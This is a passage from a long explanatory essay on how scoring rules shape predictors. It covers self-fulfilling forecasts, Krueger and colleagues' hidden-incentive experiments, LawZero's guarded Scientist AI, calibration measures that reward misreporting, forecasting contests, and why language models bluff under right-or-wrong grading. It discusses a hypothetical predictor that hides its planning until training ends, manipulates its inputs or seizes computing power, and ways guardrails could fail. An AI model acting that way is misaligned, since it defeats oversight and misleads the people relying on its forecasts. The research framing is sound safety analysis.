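Langosco doubts that this is enough for a very capable predictor. Such a system makes thousands of small decisions every second about which inputs to attend to, which calculations to run and when to stop and answer. Training has shaped all of these decisions to improve its predictions. If the system later becomes able to break into the computer it runs on and gain more processing power, the natural way to generalise is to use this ability for prediction too. He says this doesn't necessarily follow, but thinks we should expect it by default. He doesn't propose a fix.

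A commenter objected that gradient training solves a different problem from the one Langosco feared. Write L(a; b) for the expected penalty of predictor a on the data that arise when people use predictor b. The best possible score in use belongs to the predictor μ that minimises L(μ; μ), which includes its effect on its own data. Gradient training takes the data as given and fits μ to them. In the commenter's view, it therefore reduces something more like

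L(μ; μ) − minₘ L(m; μ),

which is how far μ falls short of the best predictor for the data that μ itself brings about.

The concert forecasts show the difference. A predictor that announces 0.8 has a total of 1.15. An honest predictor facing the same ten questions, one in the hills and nine at the coast, would have a total of 0.25 + 9 × 0.09 = 1.06, so the exaggerating predictor's shortfall is 0.09. A predictor that answers 0.5 and stays in the hills has a much worse total, 2.50. Its shortfall is zero, because no predictor could do better on those ten questions.

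Langosco replied that he had assumed fixed data throughout, and that a capable enough system could work out how to influence the world at its first attempt, without having practised in training. The commenter answered that if part of the network makes a prediction worse now to improve later ones, the penalty rises at once and training weakens that part, while nothing in training strengthens it. Langosco thought such a part would not make any predictions worse during training. At first it would be too weak to do anything except predict, and once it was strong enough to understand its situation, it would behave well until training ended.

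This did not persuade the commenter. A predictor that works in training but crashes in use would pass the same test, and nobody expects gradient descent to produce that predictor in particular. Training also has to pass through many imperfect versions of the predictor first. A version that plans ahead but can't yet tell reliably whether it is in training would sometimes manipulate at the wrong moment, and training would discourage its planning because of the worse score. Learning not to plan is also easier than learning to plan without being caught.

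The two also disagreed about whether the shortfall is safe to minimise. Langosco pointed out that a predictor could reduce it to zero by filling its own input with random noise, since no rival could then do better. The commenter doubted that training would lead to this, because an input that was almost all noise would still contain some pattern. Learning that pattern would lower the current penalty, whereas adding more noise would not.

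The commenter is right about what training rewards, because a predictor trained on fixed data cannot improve its score by changing the world. The remaining part of Langosco's argument is a claim about generalisation. The CoinRun programs showed that two behaviours can score equally in training and differ afterwards, but running to the right is easy to learn, and it is not obvious that hidden long-range planning is too. Langosco says he is far less certain of his argument than he would be of a theorem.

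### Selection from outside

Even when each training step is myopic, developers often add a second process that compares several trained models and keeps the best. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested the effect of this second process in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning algorithm causes in its own future inputs. They call an incentive to cause such a shift "hidden" when exploiting it would improve the score but the algorithm behaves as if the incentive did not exist.

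They built two tasks simple enough that a learner would almost certainly exploit any incentive it could detect. In the prediction task, the learner guesses two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so guessing zero for both gives the lowest expected squared error at that step. But if the learner's guess for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, always guessing zero gives an average total squared error of 2 per step. Guessing just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to the expected error at the current step and removes 1 from the next. Doing this at every step lowers the average to about 1.25.

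Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side. At the end of each fixed-length interval, it ranks the learners by their score on the interval's last step, replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. A learner whose guess has drifted above 0.5 tends to rank well, so the procedure copies it. With large populations, the learners often ended up making the worse guess, although the penalty had not changed.

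The other task is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting gains half a point now and loses a whole point at the next step, so constant defection earns −½ per step and constant cooperation earns 0. The learners were set up to maximise only the immediate reward, so the intended behaviour was to defect. Ordinary policy-gradient learners defected when there was no outer selection process. With population-based training, many cooperated, especially in large populations with short intervals between rounds of selection.

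Some learners cooperated even when the interval was a single step, which is too short for the selection process to reward patience. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection favours cooperation here because of a correlation between steps. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated at the previous step too, so it is more likely to be in the better row of the table.

They found support for this in Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. They ran it with no outer selection and again counted only immediate rewards. If defection and cooperation were equally common as the previous move, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating. But the learner tends to repeat its last move, so most defections follow a defection and earn −½, while most cooperative moves follow cooperation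 and earn 0. This can make the two estimates equal. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Counting only immediate rewards is therefore not enough to make an algorithm's behaviour myopic.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the task after every step. A learner that gives up part of its score then leaves the benefit to the next learner in that copy, and falls behind in the ranking. If concert forecasters rotated in this way, the one who exaggerated would lose score and another would get the easy days at the coast. Context swapping brought the unwanted behaviour close to its ordinary level in both tasks, but cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and one-step intervals.

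It didn't work well in Krueger and colleagues' third experiment, a simulated news service. A small network predicted which kind of article each user would click, and the service put one of that kind at the top. Seeing an article increased the user's interest in its subject, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. These effects were built into the simulation, so the audience changed whichever way the network was trained, usually until one type of user dominated. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. When networks of equal accuracy were compared, this extra change appeared only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that weak predictors can't exploit the incentive.

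These are toy tasks, and they don't show how often commercial systems behave this way. Hudson's 2025 simulation later produced manipulation more directly, by including the predictions' effect on a decision-maker in the training signal. Krueger and colleagues didn't have to change the signal this way; they only had to select among models whose answers had already affected their inputs.

### Assuming a myopic predictor

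Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, ask how people could safely use a very capable language model if it works as a predictor of the world. On this view, the model predicts text using some representation of how events lead people to write things that end up on the internet. They assume the model is myopic, so it makes each output the best prediction it can and never chooses early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. Such a model would not try to turn the world into a supercomputer for making predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would. This exception is serious because a faithful prediction of what a malign AI would write can itself be harmful.

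The assumption matters for language models because each word they write becomes part of the input for the next. A model that minimised its total penalty over a page of its own writing could open repetitively, because repetitive text is easy to predict. In ordinary training on existing text, the next word comes from the text whatever the model predicted, so the model's predictions can't make later words easier to predict.

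Hubinger and colleagues treat the myopic predictor as one of several possible results of training. The same training might instead produce a loose collection of rules of thumb, an agent that maximises long-run accuracy, or a deceptive agent seeking power. They are fairly hopeful because prediction is a simple objective. But they warn that if all we know about a model is that it was trained to predict, we cannot safely use it, because its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs could be anything.

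Myopia also depends on what counts as one answer. In the discussion of Langosco's essay, a commenter imagined an oracle that begins its answer, waits until people have built a second AI that takes over the world, and then finishes. The oracle optimizes only its current answer, but it can influence events before completing it. Langosco agreed that myopia works only if nobody reads a partial answer. Designers of a language model would have to decide whether an answer is a word, a paragraph or a whole conversation. A model that is myopic about conversations might still choose its early words to make the later ones easier to predict. Even a predictor that ignores later questions can gain by influencing the outcome it is forecasting now, as the fundraising forecaster did.

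### LawZero's disinterested predictor

Bengio and colleagues try to produce this indifference through consequence-invariant training, which ignores the effects of deployed forecasts. It would therefore penalise the concert predictor for announcing 0.8 and give it no credit for the easier days that followed. Their predictor is the core of "Scientist AI", a design from LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced their paper as a formal safety case. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, compares the predictor to a weather model, which has no stake in the weather.

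The paper also expresses this indifference as a symmetry. Some relabellings of future events, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss, leave the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. Training must treat a predictor and its counterpart under any such relabelling in the same way.

One example shows what the symmetry would and wouldn't rule out in a finished predictor. A marker moves left or right along a line, and moderate forecasts of its direction are self-fulfilling, so a predictor could use them to steer it. Swapping left and right is an allowed relabelling, so a predictor with this symmetry must push left at position 3 as hard as it pushes right at −3. It can't drive the marker to position 5 from both 3 and −3, because that would require pushing right at both. But it can drive the marker to 0, since pushing left at 3 and right at −3 fits the symmetry. Bengio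 and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They require the symmetry only of the training process, because a partly trained predictor's errors would almost certainly break it.

In use, a surrounding program adds a *guardrail*: before releasing an answer, it has the predictor estimate how much the release would raise the odds of a harm the designers specified, and it withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with the guardrail, it raises the odds of that harm by more than a set limit compared with giving no answers.

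The safety theorem sorts all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the parameters are random. Let C be a limit on how many times training can multiply that share within a band. Then, at every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If dangerous predictors made up at most one in a million of any band (R), and training multiplied their share by at most 100 (C), the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most 1 in 10,000. Training can move predictors from one band to another, but the dangerous share of every band stays at or below C × R, so the overall share does too. It is hard to show that C and R are small, and the paper says that neither can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that R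 is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not prove the claim.

To suggest how small R might be, Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Gradually harming 100 users might require it to misjudge 100 replies to each, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call the numbers illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But this figure is so small almost entirely because it does assume independence, and a single learned misjudgement about what harms people could produce thousands of these errors together.

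C should be small if training favours dangerous predictors only by accident, through visible features such as capability or coherence. If Langosco is right to expect capability and consequentialism to develop together, that accident would be likely. According to the paper, a hidden planner would have to either reveal its planning in the reasoning the system writes out or make a coordinated pattern of errors about harm, which would raise its training loss. The claim about errors depends on training that covers the questions about harm that will arise in use, which the paper requires.

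The argument also works only if a perfectly honest predictor would be safe behind the guardrail. It might not be, because many answers that each add an acceptable risk could together add a large one. The theorem doesn't cover interactions between several such predictors either.

A later training run may include observations made after deployment. In the concert example, the next predictor would then learn mostly from coastal days, because its predecessor had sent the organiser there. The new predictor would get no reward for this. But a company that kept whichever predictor had the lowest error after a month with customers would be doing by hand what population-based training did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

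*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, which appeared before the 2026 paper, objects that a successful Scientist AI would have the same alignment failures as AI agents, and that the method for building one has practical and theoretical flaws. The 2026 paper limits its claims to the predictor. It accepts that a system combining the predictor with an untrusted agent may itself be an agent, and leaves the safety of such systems to future work. Yet Wiblin says that guarding agents is the near-term use Bengio has in mind.

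## Forecasters judged on a whole record

The concert predictor exaggerated because its answers changed later questions. A scoring system can create a similar incentive even when the questions and the weather are fixed, if it evaluates a forecaster's record as a whole instead of scoring each day separately. Calibration targets and prizes for the best forecaster both create this incentive.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain on ten days because that is what she believes, and it rains on eight of them. She knows that the next six days will be dry. If she honestly says 0% on all six, her record at 50% is still eight wet days out of ten. If she hides what she knows and says 50% on all six, her record improves to eight wet days out of sixteen, which is perfect calibration.

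The usual measure here is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. For each probability p that the forecaster used, count the days n_p on which she used it and find the fraction r_p of those days on which it rained. Over T days,

ECE = Σ (n_p/T) × |r_p − p|.

The honest record has an ECE of (10/16) × |0.8 − 0.5| = 0.1875, since the six forecasts of 0% add no error. The Brier score ranks the two records in the opposite order.

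| Forecast for the six dry days | ECE | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (honest) | 0.1875 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 4.0 |

Under squared error, each dry day the forecaster gave a 50% chance of rain adds 0.25 to her penalty, and her later forecasts can't reduce the penalty for the first ten days. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in ECE, so a new error can offset an old one.

### How much misreporting gains

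*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) calls a calibration measure *truthful* if a forecaster who knows the true probability of each day's outcome, given what has happened so far, at least approximately minimises her expected error by reporting that probability. This must hold however the weather behaves.

One test of existing measures uses days that come in threes. The first day has a 50% chance of rain, the second is always dry and the third always wet. An honest forecaster gives the chance of rain as 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 300 days she makes 100 forecasts of 50%, and the number of wet days among them differs from 50 by about four on average, so her expected calibration error (ECE) averages 0.013.

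A strategic forecaster also says 50% on the first day. If it rains, she says 50% again on the second day, which she knows will be dry. If it stays dry, she says 50% on the third day, which she knows will be wet. Every group of three then adds one wet and one dry day to her 50% record, and her ECE is exactly zero.

The gap becomes much larger if the uncertain days have slightly different probabilities, such as 0.451, 0.452 and so on. The honest forecaster uses each of these numbers only once, so the observed frequency of rain for each is either 0 or 1, which differs from the forecast by about a half. Her ECE stays at about 0.17 however many days she forecasts. The strategic forecaster rounds all these probabilities to 50%, makes the same corrections as before, and still has an ECE of zero.

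*Smooth calibration error* avoids penalising such tiny differences. It multiplies each day's error, outcome minus forecast, by a weight between −1 and 1 that may change only gradually with the forecast, and takes the largest average that any such weighting gives. Errors on forecasts of 0.451 and 0.452 can then cancel. But in the original example, the strategic forecaster still gets a score of zero, while the honest one is penalised for chance variation in the coin tosses.

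| Measure | Honest forecaster's average error | Strategic forecaster's average error |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | stays above a fixed level | 0 |
| Smooth calibration error | shrinks like 1/√T | 0 |
| U-calibration error | shrinks like 1/√T | shrinks like 1/T |

Haghtalab and colleagues prove these gaps with purpose-built examples. U-calibration, in the last row, compares the forecaster with the best single probability she could have repeated every day, using whichever bounded proper scoring rule makes her look worst. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) finds a wider gap for U-calibration, where an honest forecaster's average error does not shrink, while a strategic forecaster's shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T.

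Misreporting can improve a forecaster's score even when the weather isn't contrived. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that whenever the days are independent and their probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, honest reporting has a smooth calibration error of order 1/√T, and some strategy reduces it to nearly 1/T. The forecaster has no certain days to use for corrections, but she only has to shift each new forecast to offset her earlier errors.

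### Truthful measures and what they cost

A measure that gave every forecaster a score of zero would be perfectly truthful but useless. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore add two requirements. A measure is *complete* if the average error of a forecaster who reports the right probabilities shrinks towards zero as the record grows, and *sound* if the average error of a forecaster who reports the wrong ones does not. Squared error is truthful and sound but not complete, because a forecaster who correctly says 50% for every toss of a fair coin has an average error of 0.25, however long the record.

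Their own measure meets both requirements and is approximately truthful. A coin toss for each day decides whether that day counts, and the measure is the smooth calibration error on the days that count, averaged over all possible outcomes of the tosses. The forecaster can no longer cancel a particular past error with a new one, because the scorer might count only one of the two. In the example with days in threes, the strategic forecaster's advantage disappears. Each of her corrected pairs now contributes a random error with the same distribution as the honest forecaster's single coin toss, so over 300 days both have an expected error of about 0.009.

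Honesty is still not always the best response under this measure, though the incentive to misreport is weaker than under ECE. The theorem guarantees only that an honest forecaster's expected error, calculated before the first day, is at most a constant multiple of the lowest achievable. After a bad start, she can gain by misreporting. In the dry-days example, the honest record has an error of 0.094 under the new measure, and the dishonest one has an error of 0.049.

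Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, prove that no complete and sound measure is exactly truthful for a forecaster who reports day by day. Their simplest argument covers measures that ignore the order of the days. Suppose n days with a 50% chance of rain precede n days of certain rain, and the first n days all turn out dry. An honest forecaster then has n dry days at 50% and n wet days at 100%, which looks badly miscalibrated. If she keeps saying 50% to the end, she has n dry and n wet days at 50%, which looks perfectly calibrated. When n is large, a complete and sound measure must assign a lower error to the second record. The first n days are all dry with a probability of only 1/2ⁿ, but a forecaster who lies in this one case and is honest in all others has a lower expected error than one who is always honest.

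For measures that do take order into account, Gokul and colleagues compare two ways of producing a record:

- The forecaster always says 50%, and it rains half the time.
- She says 50% on days that turn out dry and 100% on days that turn out wet, again half of each.

Only the first strategy is calibrated, so its expected error must be lower once the record is long enough. Changing the first strategy into the second one day at a time must therefore raise the expected error at some step. That step changes only her forecast for one wet day, from 50% to 100%. So there must be some history after which a forecaster who knows that rain is certain does better by saying 50%.

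The argument guarantees only a tiny gain, because the history in question may be extremely rare. For a 30-day record, the gain is at least about one ten-billionth of the difference between the two expected errors. Gokul and colleagues also show that measures can be very nearly truthful. They take a measure such as smooth calibration error, subtract an allowance for bad luck, count anything below zero as zero, and add a little squared error. Bad luck then rarely adds to an honest forecaster's measured error, so she has little error to make up for. The ratio between her expected error and the lowest achievable expected error approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as the record grows.

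The drawback of the allowance is that some miscalibration goes almost unpenalised. The allowance has to shrink more slowly than 1/√T, where T is the number of forecasts. One permitted choice is 1/T^(1/4), which is about 0.03 for a million forecasts, so a smooth calibration error of up to three percentage points would be penalised only through the small squared-error term. For short records, the allowance would cover much larger errors.

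According to Gokul and colleagues, exactly truthful measures exist for forecasts that the scorer treats as one batch. They are impossible day by day because the forecaster sees her record before she adds to it. The day-by-day guarantees also assume that her forecasts don't affect the weather. Haghtalab and colleagues give a case where they do. If the first forecast is 0%, every later day is dry, and otherwise every later day has a 50% chance of rain. Like the concert predictor, a forecaster can then lie once to get easier questions, and she scores better on their measure by doing so.

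### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster can also become calibrated while knowing nothing about the weather. Haghtalab and colleagues credit Foster and Vohra with the first proof, published in 1998. An opponent chooses each day's weather, knowing the forecaster's method and everything that has happened. The forecaster may choose at random between several forecasts, and the opponent must choose the weather before seeing which one she draws. Her expected ECE still falls towards zero. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) gives the rate as 1/T^(1/3), and later researchers have improved it slightly.

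She needs the randomness. If the opponent could work out her forecast in advance, he would make it rain whenever she was going to say less than 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast would then be off by at least 50 percentage points.

To see how randomising helps, suppose she forecasts in steps of ten percentage points and keeps a tally for each step. She has said 40% on ten days, and it rained on six of them, two more than the forecast implied. She has said 50% on another ten days, and it rained on three of them, two fewer than the forecast implied. Today she tosses a coin to decide between 40% and 50%.

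| Today's weather | If she says 40% | If she says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | surplus grows from 2 to 2.6 | shortfall shrinks from 2 to 1.5 |
| Dry | surplus shrinks from 2 to 1.6 | shortfall grows from 2 to 2.5 |

Whatever the opponent does, one of her two forecasts reduces the error in her record and the other increases it by a similar amount. She can always find such a pair, or else a step with no error. Forecasts of 0% can't have too few wet days and forecasts of 100% can't have too many, so somewhere in between, a step with too many is next to one with too few. If the two errors differ in size, she chooses the step with the smaller error more often. Over time this brings her average error down to roughly the gap between neighbouring steps, and she can use finer steps as the record gets longer.

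Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, survey defensive forecasting, a family of methods that forecast by correcting past errors. The name comes from Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005). In the survey's first example, the average forecast only has to match the fraction of wet days, which is an even weaker target than calibration. A forecaster can achieve this by saying 0% on the first day, then 100% after each wet day and 0% after each dry day. Her forecasts then add up to the number of wet days before the last day, so over T days her average forecast differs from the fraction of wet days by at most 1/T. If wet and dry days alternate, starting with a wet one, she is wrong every day and still meets the target.

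The general method summarises past errors as a function S(p) of the forecast p that she might give next. Roughly, S(p) is positive if it has rained too often on days when she gave forecasts similar to p, and negative if it has rained too seldom. She then follows three rules:

1. If S(1) is zero or more, she says 100%.
2. Otherwise, if S(0) is zero or less, she says 0%.
3. Otherwise S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so she searches for a value of p in between where S(p) = 0, and says that.

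Under any of these rules, today's error can't reinforce the accumulated errors, whether or not it rains. The average error on the chosen tests therefore falls at least as fast as a constant divided by √T. This method needs no random choice, even against an opponent who sees the forecast first, because S changes continuously and so must cross zero. ECE required a random choice because it changes abruptly when a forecast moves from 0.451 to 0.452.

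Perdomo and Recht defend these methods as useful, without claiming that the methods reveal what will happen. The tests can include other information, such as the season or expert advice, and the same bookkeeping yields near-optimal methods for combining that advice and for making repeated decisions. Perdomo and Recht point out that the guarantee covers only the past record. Using past frequencies to predict the future requires a separate assumption, which no statistic of that record can confirm.

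These results undermine calibration as evidence of knowledge in different ways. The examples of Haghtalab and colleagues show that when two forecasters know the same amount, the one who conceals some of it can be better calibrated. Foster and Vohra's theorem shows that someone who knows nothing can produce a long, well-calibrated record. Defensive forecasting extends this to any suitable list of tests announced in advance, so passing more of them proves little unless the tests involve information that a forecaster could use only by understanding it. A proper score is better evidence. If wet and dry days alternate, someone who always gives a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated over any even number of days but has a squared error of 0.25 a day, while someone who has noticed the pattern can forecast with no error.

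Calibration is still valuable to people who use the forecasts. Hartline and colleagues explain that expected calibration error (ECE) limits how much anyone can lose by taking the stated probabilities at face value in a decision with bounded stakes. Smooth calibration error gives no such direct protection. In their example, a predictor gives a 50.01% chance of rain on every dry day and 49.99% on every wet day. Its smooth calibration error is only about 0.01%, because its forecasts are so close to a constant 50%, but its ECE is 50.01%. A person who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% will carry it only on dry days.

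### Several forecasts of one event

Even a plain sum of proper scores can reward a forecaster for staying silent if she forecasts the same event more than once. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) considers a market that pays each forecaster for her improvement over the previous forecast. An expert predicts a company's earnings from hints. Each hint is equally likely to be too high or too low, always by the same unknown amount, so two hints that differ average to the exact figure. The expert gets one hint on Sunday, the public gets one on Monday, and the expert gets another on Tuesday.

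If she publishes her first hint, there is a 50% chance that the public's hint differs from it. If they differ, the answer is public on Monday and she has nothing left to add. If she stays silent, she has seen three hints by Tuesday, and there is a 75% chance that they are not all the same. The logarithmic score rewards an exact answer so heavily that she should stay silent on Sunday.

Ban proposes giving smaller rewards for later improvements. Under mild conditions, a steep enough discount makes reporting honestly and promptly the best response. The discount fails when, given the outcome, the hints determine one another exactly, as in this example. If the forecasters' information follows bell curves, the logarithmic score already secures prompt, honest reports when their signals are only weakly correlated, but squared error never does for repeated forecasts.

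### Prizes for the best forecaster

MacKay's football tournament showed players adjusting their forecasts to protect a lead or catch up. Forecasters have an incentive to do this even before anyone has a lead. Suppose two forecasters both believe an event has probability 0.6, and whoever has the better Brier score wins a prize. If both say 0.6, they tie, and a coin toss gives each a 50% chance of winning. If one says 0.61 instead, she scores better whenever the event happens, so she has a 60% chance of winning.

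Her rival can reply with 62%, and the forecasts keep rising. They stop only when both forecasters say 100%, although both believe the probability is 60%. Neither can then gain by lowering her forecast, because the lower forecast wins only if the event doesn't happen, which has a probability of 40%.

The temptation grows with the number of entrants. If ten people all honestly say 0.6, each has a 10% chance of the prize, and any one of them could raise her chance to 60% by switching to 0.61. All ten saying 100% wouldn't be stable either, because a single dissenter would win 40% of the time. One stable arrangement has six people saying 100% and four saying 0%, which gives each a 10% chance. Someone who switched from 100% to 0% would have an 8% chance, someone who switched from 0% to 100% would have 8.6%, and someone who said anything in between would never win.

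Nobody reports 0.6 in this arrangement, but the ten reports still average 0.6, so an organiser who wants only an average may not mind. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, cite a model by Lichtendahl and others in which competition distorts individual forecasts but makes their simple average more accurate than that of honest forecasts. They reply that better ways of combining forecasts consistently beat the simple average in practice, and can use honest reports.

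Asking more questions doesn't solve the problem. If a rival honestly says 0.6 for each of ten unrelated events, a player can copy nine of these forecasts, change the tenth to 0.61, and win 60% of the time. Changing three of them to 0.61 raises this to 65%, because she wins if at least two of those three events happen. Andrew Landgraf used a more elaborate version to win a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results, run by the data-science company Kaggle. He told the company that he modelled the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

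### Contests decided by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without a random element can make honesty strictly the best response. With a fixed number of entrants and events, a contest can assign winners to the possible sets of outcomes in only finitely many ways. But a forecaster can hold infinitely many beliefs, so some different reports must lead to the same winner whatever the outcomes. When her honest report is one of these, she has no reason to prefer it to the others.

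Their solution is a lottery in which better forecasts get better odds. Let R be a proper score between 0 and 1, such as one minus the squared error. With n entrants and one event, entrant i wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (her R − the average R of the others).

These probabilities add up to 1. As in Hudson's zero-sum scoring for rival predictors, an entrant can't change the scores subtracted from her own, so honesty gives her the best chance of winning. Dividing each score by the total would also make the probabilities add up to 1, but it would bias the reports because the total varies with the outcome.

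Suppose two forecasters both believe an event has a 60% chance of happening, and one reports 60%. The other has a 50% chance of winning if she also reports 60%, 49.995% if she reports 61% and 42% if she reports 100%. Honesty is still best even if she suspects that her rival knows more. When there are several events, the organiser averages each entrant's winning probabilities across them.

The best forecaster often loses, however. If the true probability is 0.9, and one forecaster says 0.9 while the other says 0.5, the first wins only 58% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues prove that for two forecasters and one event, under mild conditions, no strictly truthful contest that always favours the more accurate forecaster can do better. With n entrants, the formula never gives anyone more than a 2/n chance of winning, so even a perfect forecaster facing 99 hopeless ones would win at most 2%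 of the time. The score must also have fixed limits, which excludes the logarithmic score.

A second design holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of independent events grows, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100%. Entrants do best by reporting honestly only if they think news about one event would not change their forecasts of the others. That may be reasonable for unrelated questions, but not for the results of the same election in neighbouring states.

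The lottery method can need a very large number of events. Suppose every event has a true probability of 0.6, and one forecaster always says 0.6 while her only rival always says 0.7. She wins each lottery with probability 0.505, so she needs about 27,000 events to have a 95% chance of the prize. If both could be relied on to give these forecasts in an ordinary contest for the best Brier score, about 260 events would be enough.

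## Language models marked right or wrong

Most question-answering tests for language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model's score, called its *accuracy*, is the share of questions it answers correctly. Designers usually want a model to admit when it doesn't know something, but these tests never reward it for doing so.

Suppose someone asks a model for a stranger's birthday, and the model's best guess has probability p of being right. Guessing has an expected score of p and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Even a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Like the weather forecaster who had to answer "rain" or "dry", the model scores best by always giving the most likely answer.

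Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never a best response to right-or-wrong marking, whatever the test-taker believes, because some guess always has a chance of being right. If a question has n possible answers and at least one is correct, their probabilities of being correct add up to at least 1, so the most likely one has a probability of at least 1/n. The paper calls a plausible falsehood a *hallucination* and compares a model that produces one to a student bluffing in an exam.

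### Charging for wrong answers

A penalty for wrong answers changes the best response. If a wrong answer costs k points and "I don't know" still scores 0, answering has an expected score of

p − k(1 − p),

which is positive when p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the marker sets k/(1 + k) = t, which gives k = t/(1 − t). The expected score then simplifies to (p − t)/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p exceeds t.

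For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. If a model is 80% sure, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. If it is 60% sure, the expected score is −0.6, so it should say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.

| Confidence in the answer | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
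|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Examiners have long used penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues mention several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. On a one-point multiple-choice question with five options, deducting a quarter of a point for a wrong answer makes the average score from blind guessing zero.

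A marker can give 1 point for a right answer, t for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, instead of deducting points for errors. The incentives are the same, because subtracting t from every mark and dividing by 1 − t gives the scheme with penalties. Under both, the best response depends only on whether the model's confidence is above t. When t is 0.75, a model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure should both answer, so their marks do not show how confident each one is.

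Kalai and colleagues want each question to state its confidence threshold, t. If the penalty is secret, a model that abstains often enough for a penalty of 9 will score lower than one that answers more often when the penalty turns out to be 1, so only a model that is always right can be best in every case. If the question states t, the best policy is always to answer when confidence exceeds t and otherwise abstain. They call this *behavioural calibration*. A tester can check for it by comparing right and wrong answers at different thresholds, without asking the model for probabilities.

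### Errors from learning to predict text

Kalai and colleagues attribute errors to pretraining as well as to grading. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict a large body of text. They argue that this stage would produce errors even if every statement in the text were true.

Pretraining uses the logarithmic score, which rewards honest probabilities. If the text contains no clue to a stranger's birthday, an honest prediction gives each date a probability of about 1/365. But to write an answer, the model draws a single date from this distribution. That date is wrong about 364 times out of 365, and the written answer doesn't show how uncertain the prediction was.

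The general argument compares writing with a yes-or-no task, deciding whether a given text is valid. Half the texts in this task come from the training distribution and are valid, and the other half are errors picked at random. The model's own probabilities can do the sorting: a text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

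rate of written errors ≥ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid texts. The quantity δ is the difference between the model's own writing and the training text in how often each has a probability above the cut-off. It is a weak measure of miscalibration.

The factor of 2 comes from the two kinds of sorting mistake. If the sorter accepts an error, the model must give that text a probability above 1/|E|, while the text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the sorting task. If the sorter rejects valid texts, the model has given them too little probability. A calibrated model writes low-probability texts, as a group, as often as they occur in the training distribution. When errors far outnumber valid texts, valid texts can account for only a little of this low-probability output, so the rest must be errors.

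Pretraining tends to make δ small. If δ were large, the model could lower its penalty by scaling all the probabilities above the cut-off up or down together, and a flexible enough model would learn to do so.

When a birthday never appears in the training text, the sorter can't distinguish the true date from the false ones, so it is wrong half the time and the bound on written errors is close to 100%. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts are like this using Alan Turing's idea that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in training, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts an allowance for chance that matters for smaller collections. For a perfectly calibrated model, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% with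 a million training examples and about 18% with a hundred million.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove these errors. A calibrated model learns how often that answer follows a question in the text, and guesses the rest of the time. That frequency depends on what the writers knew, which may have little to do with what the model has learned.

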